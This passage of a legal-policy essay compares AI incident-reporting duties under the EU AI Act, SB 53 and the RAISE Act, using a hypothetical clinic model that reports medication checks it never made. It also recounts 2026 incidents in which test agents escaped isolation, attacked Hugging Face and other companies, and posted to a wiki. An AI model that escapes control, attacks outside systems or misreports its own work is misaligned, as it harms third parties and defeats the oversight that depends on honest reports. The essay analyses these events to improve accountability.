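It is debatable whether Article 73 has any effect yet. The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the reporting duty as in force since August 2, 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date. But the rules that classify systems as "high-risk" are in Chapter III, so a developer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that there is nothing to report before then.

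Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

### California and New York

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty in American law to disclose dangerous behavior by an AI model. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain data breaches. A company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behavior caused neither kind of incident.

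SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage,
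- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to bring out that behavior.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | AI Act: deployers | AI Act: developers of high-risk systems | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
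|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to suspect a danger, or a serious incident | A serious incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | Without undue delay, or immediately | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The developer and the national authority | The national authority or the AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency |
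| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Usually set by each country | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Fines for deployers are limited to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower amount applies. Authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company reported its own infringement, which allows a discount like the one Arlen and Kraakman recommend but does not guarantee it.

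The laws mostly keep incident reports confidential. Authorities applying the AI Act must protect trade secrets but can still issue warnings. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. These rules restrict what officials may release, but they do not stop a patient who sues a clinic from demanding the clinic's own copy of a report.

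### The clinic at three moments

| What the clinic knows | Its duty under the AI Act | The developer's duty under the AI Act | Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious log entry | Report and stop using the system if the entry gives reason to suspect a danger | None until it learns of the danger | None |
| A confirmed fault, but no injury | Tell the developer and the authority, and stop using the system | Investigate and tell the authority | None |
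| A seriously injured patient | Tell the developer immediately, then the authority | Report within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies | Almost certainly none |

A single log entry can be enough to create a duty. Suppose the clinic reads 100 messages and finds one check that the model reported but apparently never made. A faulty model that invents a check in one message in 100 would produce exactly one such entry about 37% of the time. A sound model would do so about 1% of the time if logging errors make one message in 10,000 look like an invented check. The entry then raises the chance of a fault from 20% to about 90%, or to about 50% if logging errors are ten times as common. Either way, the clinic can hardly deny that it has reason to suspect a danger.

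Once the clinic confirms the fault, it must report it, even if nobody has been hurt. In this respect a deployer's duty is broader than the developer's duty under Article 73, which begins only with a serious incident. The clinic must also stop using the system, which is expensive because nurses then have to sort the messages by hand. A manager who expects this might prefer that nobody look closely at odd entries.

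After an injury, the clinic must report the incident only if it has identified it. If the clinic never read its logs, it may know only that a patient was treated late.

In California or New York, the clinic would have no duty under these laws at any of the three moments, because it did not develop the model. The developer probably wouldn't either, because SB 53 covers deception of the developer and this model deceives its deployer, and most people wouldn't call a wrongly sorted message loss of control. California accepts reports from the public, so the clinic could report voluntarily, but only about a critical safety incident.

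American hospitals have a similar duty for medical devices. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Sorting software may count as a device, depending on what it does. This duty, too, begins when the hospital becomes aware of the event.

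### When ignorance is cheaper than reporting

A duty to report the faults a firm knows about makes auditing more expensive. At a tracing probability of 0.3, the clinic expects to pay $60,000 if it does not audit and $100,000 if it does. Suppose that reporting a fault costs another $50,000, mostly for nurses' time while the system is off. Since one model in five is faulty, this adds $10,000 to the expected cost of auditing, which rises to $110,000. The clinic now saves $50,000 by not auditing, up from $40,000, and auditing becomes worthwhile at a tracing probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5.

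As with data breaches, punishing only concealment would give the clinic no reason to look for incidents. In principle, the AI Act avoids this problem by making monitoring a separate duty. But if the authority inspects one clinic in ten each year, the fine for not monitoring must exceed $500,000 to make auditing cheaper than the expected fine. A clinic with a turnover of $5 million faces a maximum fine of 3%, or $150,000, so the authority would have to inspect more than a third of such clinics every year to achieve the same effect. The incentive is much stronger for a large hospital group, whose fine could reach €15 million.

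SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they identify such incidents, and California can penalize them for not following it. This gives them some reason to look for incidents, but each developer largely decides what to commit to in its framework.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The largest known incident began at a developer in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to reports summarized in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to understand the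 software that was scoring their test.

OpenAI did not catch the attack while it was happening. In its July 21 report, which Perez quotes, OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping it. Hugging Face did not know where the attack came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. As in the British Airways case, a reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident would have started only because an outsider noticed the intrusion.

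Other developers then searched for similar incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that these developers quickly found some that had not previously been discovered or disclosed. Merken and Scarcella mention one result, Anthropic's report that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The speed of these discoveries suggests that developers already had the evidence in their records but had not reviewed it.

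In a third episode, OpenAI's agents had been filling a dormant German wiki with their own messages since the spring. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before saying anything in public.

### The Commission's response and the research exemption

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (July 31, 2026), senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and in September the Commission confirmed that it had also received a report about the wiki. It did not say when that report arrived or which article of the Act it came under.

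OpenAI may not have had to file the wiki report. According to Hennis (2026), *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, the episode falls short of the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and there was no obvious serious harm to property. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission makes the same point about its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hennis thinks this assurance makes it easier for a company to report a borderline case. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny, so its decision is weak evidence of what an unknown clinic would do.

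The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

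The companies may have a defense, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers these tests, as The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, but it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A regulator could argue that a test met that description once the agents attacked a real company. The developers could reply that the phrase refers to planned real-world trials, not to a laboratory test that unintentionally reached outside systems. The exemption is also a weaker defense if the model under test was already on the market.

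Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the broad reading of the exemption prevails, developers will have the fewest duties to report incidents from the period when their newest models are least understood. Deployers would later buy those models without knowing how they had behaved in tests.

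### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Hennis points out that the AI Act never uses the term, while the Code of Practice uses it three times. Developers that sign the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to revise their safety frameworks and model reports. They do not have to report near misses to the AI Office as serious incidents.

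A rule that required reports only of injuries would leave out most of the evidence, because a faulty model at the clinic invents about 1,000 checks a year but injures 20 patients. The invented checks also appear in the logs immediately, while an injury may take weeks to emerge.

The objection to reporting near misses is that regulators would receive too many reports. If 100 clinics used the faulty model and reported every invented check, a single fault would produce 100,000 reports a year. Regulators had trouble with far fewer trivial notices after the GDPR took effect. Under a better rule, each clinic would file one report per recurring fault, with the number of occurrences and the model's version. A regulator would then receive 100 reports and could recognize them as one problem.

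Even one report per fault is a burden for a clinic with no technical staff. A short form would help, especially if the clinic could send the same one to the developer and the authority. A clinic will also report very few near misses if it must switch off its system each time it reports one.

### Aviation's protected reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what altitude their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had an internal reporting program and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Similarly, if a clinic finds invented checks and tells only its own staff, the other 99 clinics get no warning.

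The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because aviation workers were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports in a database and issues warnings.

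The FAA will generally not fine people or suspend their licenses for an inadvertent violation if they filed a report within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate system requires aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents.

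Trout and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI. Companies would have to disclose severe incidents, much as listed companies disclose cyberattacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a voluntary, anonymized database for other incidents and near misses, modeled on NASA's. This combination makes sense because severe incidents are hard to hide and few enough to investigate, while near misses come to light only if the people who noticed them report them.

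Pilots have incentives to report hazards that AI deployers lack. Pilots risk their own lives when a hazard goes uncorrected, while the clinic's staff do not. The FAA can also promise not to take a pilot's license, which is the penalty pilots mainly fear, but no regulator can waive the patient lawsuits that the clinic mainly fears. Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report.

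### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

Suppose the clinic discovers the model's fault halfway through the year, after the model has injured ten patients, and a court would find the clinic careless for not looking sooner. At a tracing probability of 0.3, the clinic expects to pay $150,000 of the $500,000 in harm. If it reports the fault publicly and the tracing probability rises to 0.8, it expects to pay $400,000, which is $250,000 more. If an authority discovers one in ten concealed faults, the fine for concealment must exceed $2.5 million to make reporting cheaper, far more than the AI Act allows for a small clinic.

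A rule that kept the report secret and out of court would remove that cost, but only because the patients would go without $250,000 in compensation. They might also never learn that they needed a medical examination. Regulators therefore have to choose between learning about more faults and helping more of the people those faults have injured, unless they can separate the information they need to learn about faults from the information injured people need.

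Some American laws try to keep analyses of accidents and errors out of lawsuits while leaving the facts available. In a lawsuit over a plane crash, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause as evidence, but its investigators' factual reports are generally admissible. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and clinics send analyses of their errors to specialized safety organizations and keeps those analyses out of most lawsuits, but it does not protect the patient's medical record. A similar rule for AI could protect a clinic's account of what it should have done better while leaving the logs available, much as Schwarcz and colleagues propose for data breaches. The Texas safe harbor does not do this because it limits only the state's own claims.

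Even if its analysis is protected, the clinic will still have some fear, because a patient could use the logs to prove a case. Patients also need to learn that they have a case, and a duty to tell seriously affected patients, in plain words and without admitting fault, would help them do so. But it would also make some clinics less willing to look for problems.

### Reporting by everyone who uses a model

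Matias and Zhang argue that laws like the RAISE Act cover the wrong companies, or too few of them, because they identify dangerous models by the resources needed to train them. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where it is deployed. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers built a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread, powered by publicly available models small enough to run on local machines.

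Matias and Zhang's strongest argument for including deployers concerns models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what happens after the download, so it cannot report incidents that occur then. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend through the whole supply chain. The clinic's case supports including deployers even when the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer may hold a copy of every exchange, but only the clinic's medical-records system shows that the model never opened the patient's file.

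Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strict rules for disclosing conflicts of interest. Cheaper reporting would help a clinic that already knows about a fault, but it would not persuade a clinic that saves money by not looking for faults to start looking.

The quality of reports also suffers because there is no common standard for describing or analyzing AI incidents. Two clinics could describe the same fault so differently that nobody would connect the two reports. In addition, according to Matias and Zhang, reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Incident reports therefore need to be based on logs rather than the model's own account.

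Developers may object that reports would expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an incident. These risks are a reason to keep some technical details confidential, but a warning can be useful without most of them. The other clinics need to know which version of the model invents checks, how often it does so and how to test for it.

Public warnings have another advantage over confidential reports to a regulator, which other clinics don't see. A public warning can make those clinics suspicious enough that they no longer benefit from not knowing whether their own AI misbehaves.

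Existing incident databases would rarely produce such a warning about a fault like the clinic's. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on news coverage, and invented medication checks seldom make the news. Public records can still reveal broad patterns. Perez used two language models to classify incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained.

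Insurers could collect some of the incident data that public databases miss. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share this data and describe incidents in the same way. They cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anesthesiologists studied the files of closed malpractice cases. The findings led to better practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. A profession can therefore learn about its failures from lawsuits, even though the fear of being sued discourages reporting. But a malpractice file exists only because somebody suspected an error and made a claim, so the insurers' shared data would also miss faults that no deployer looked for.
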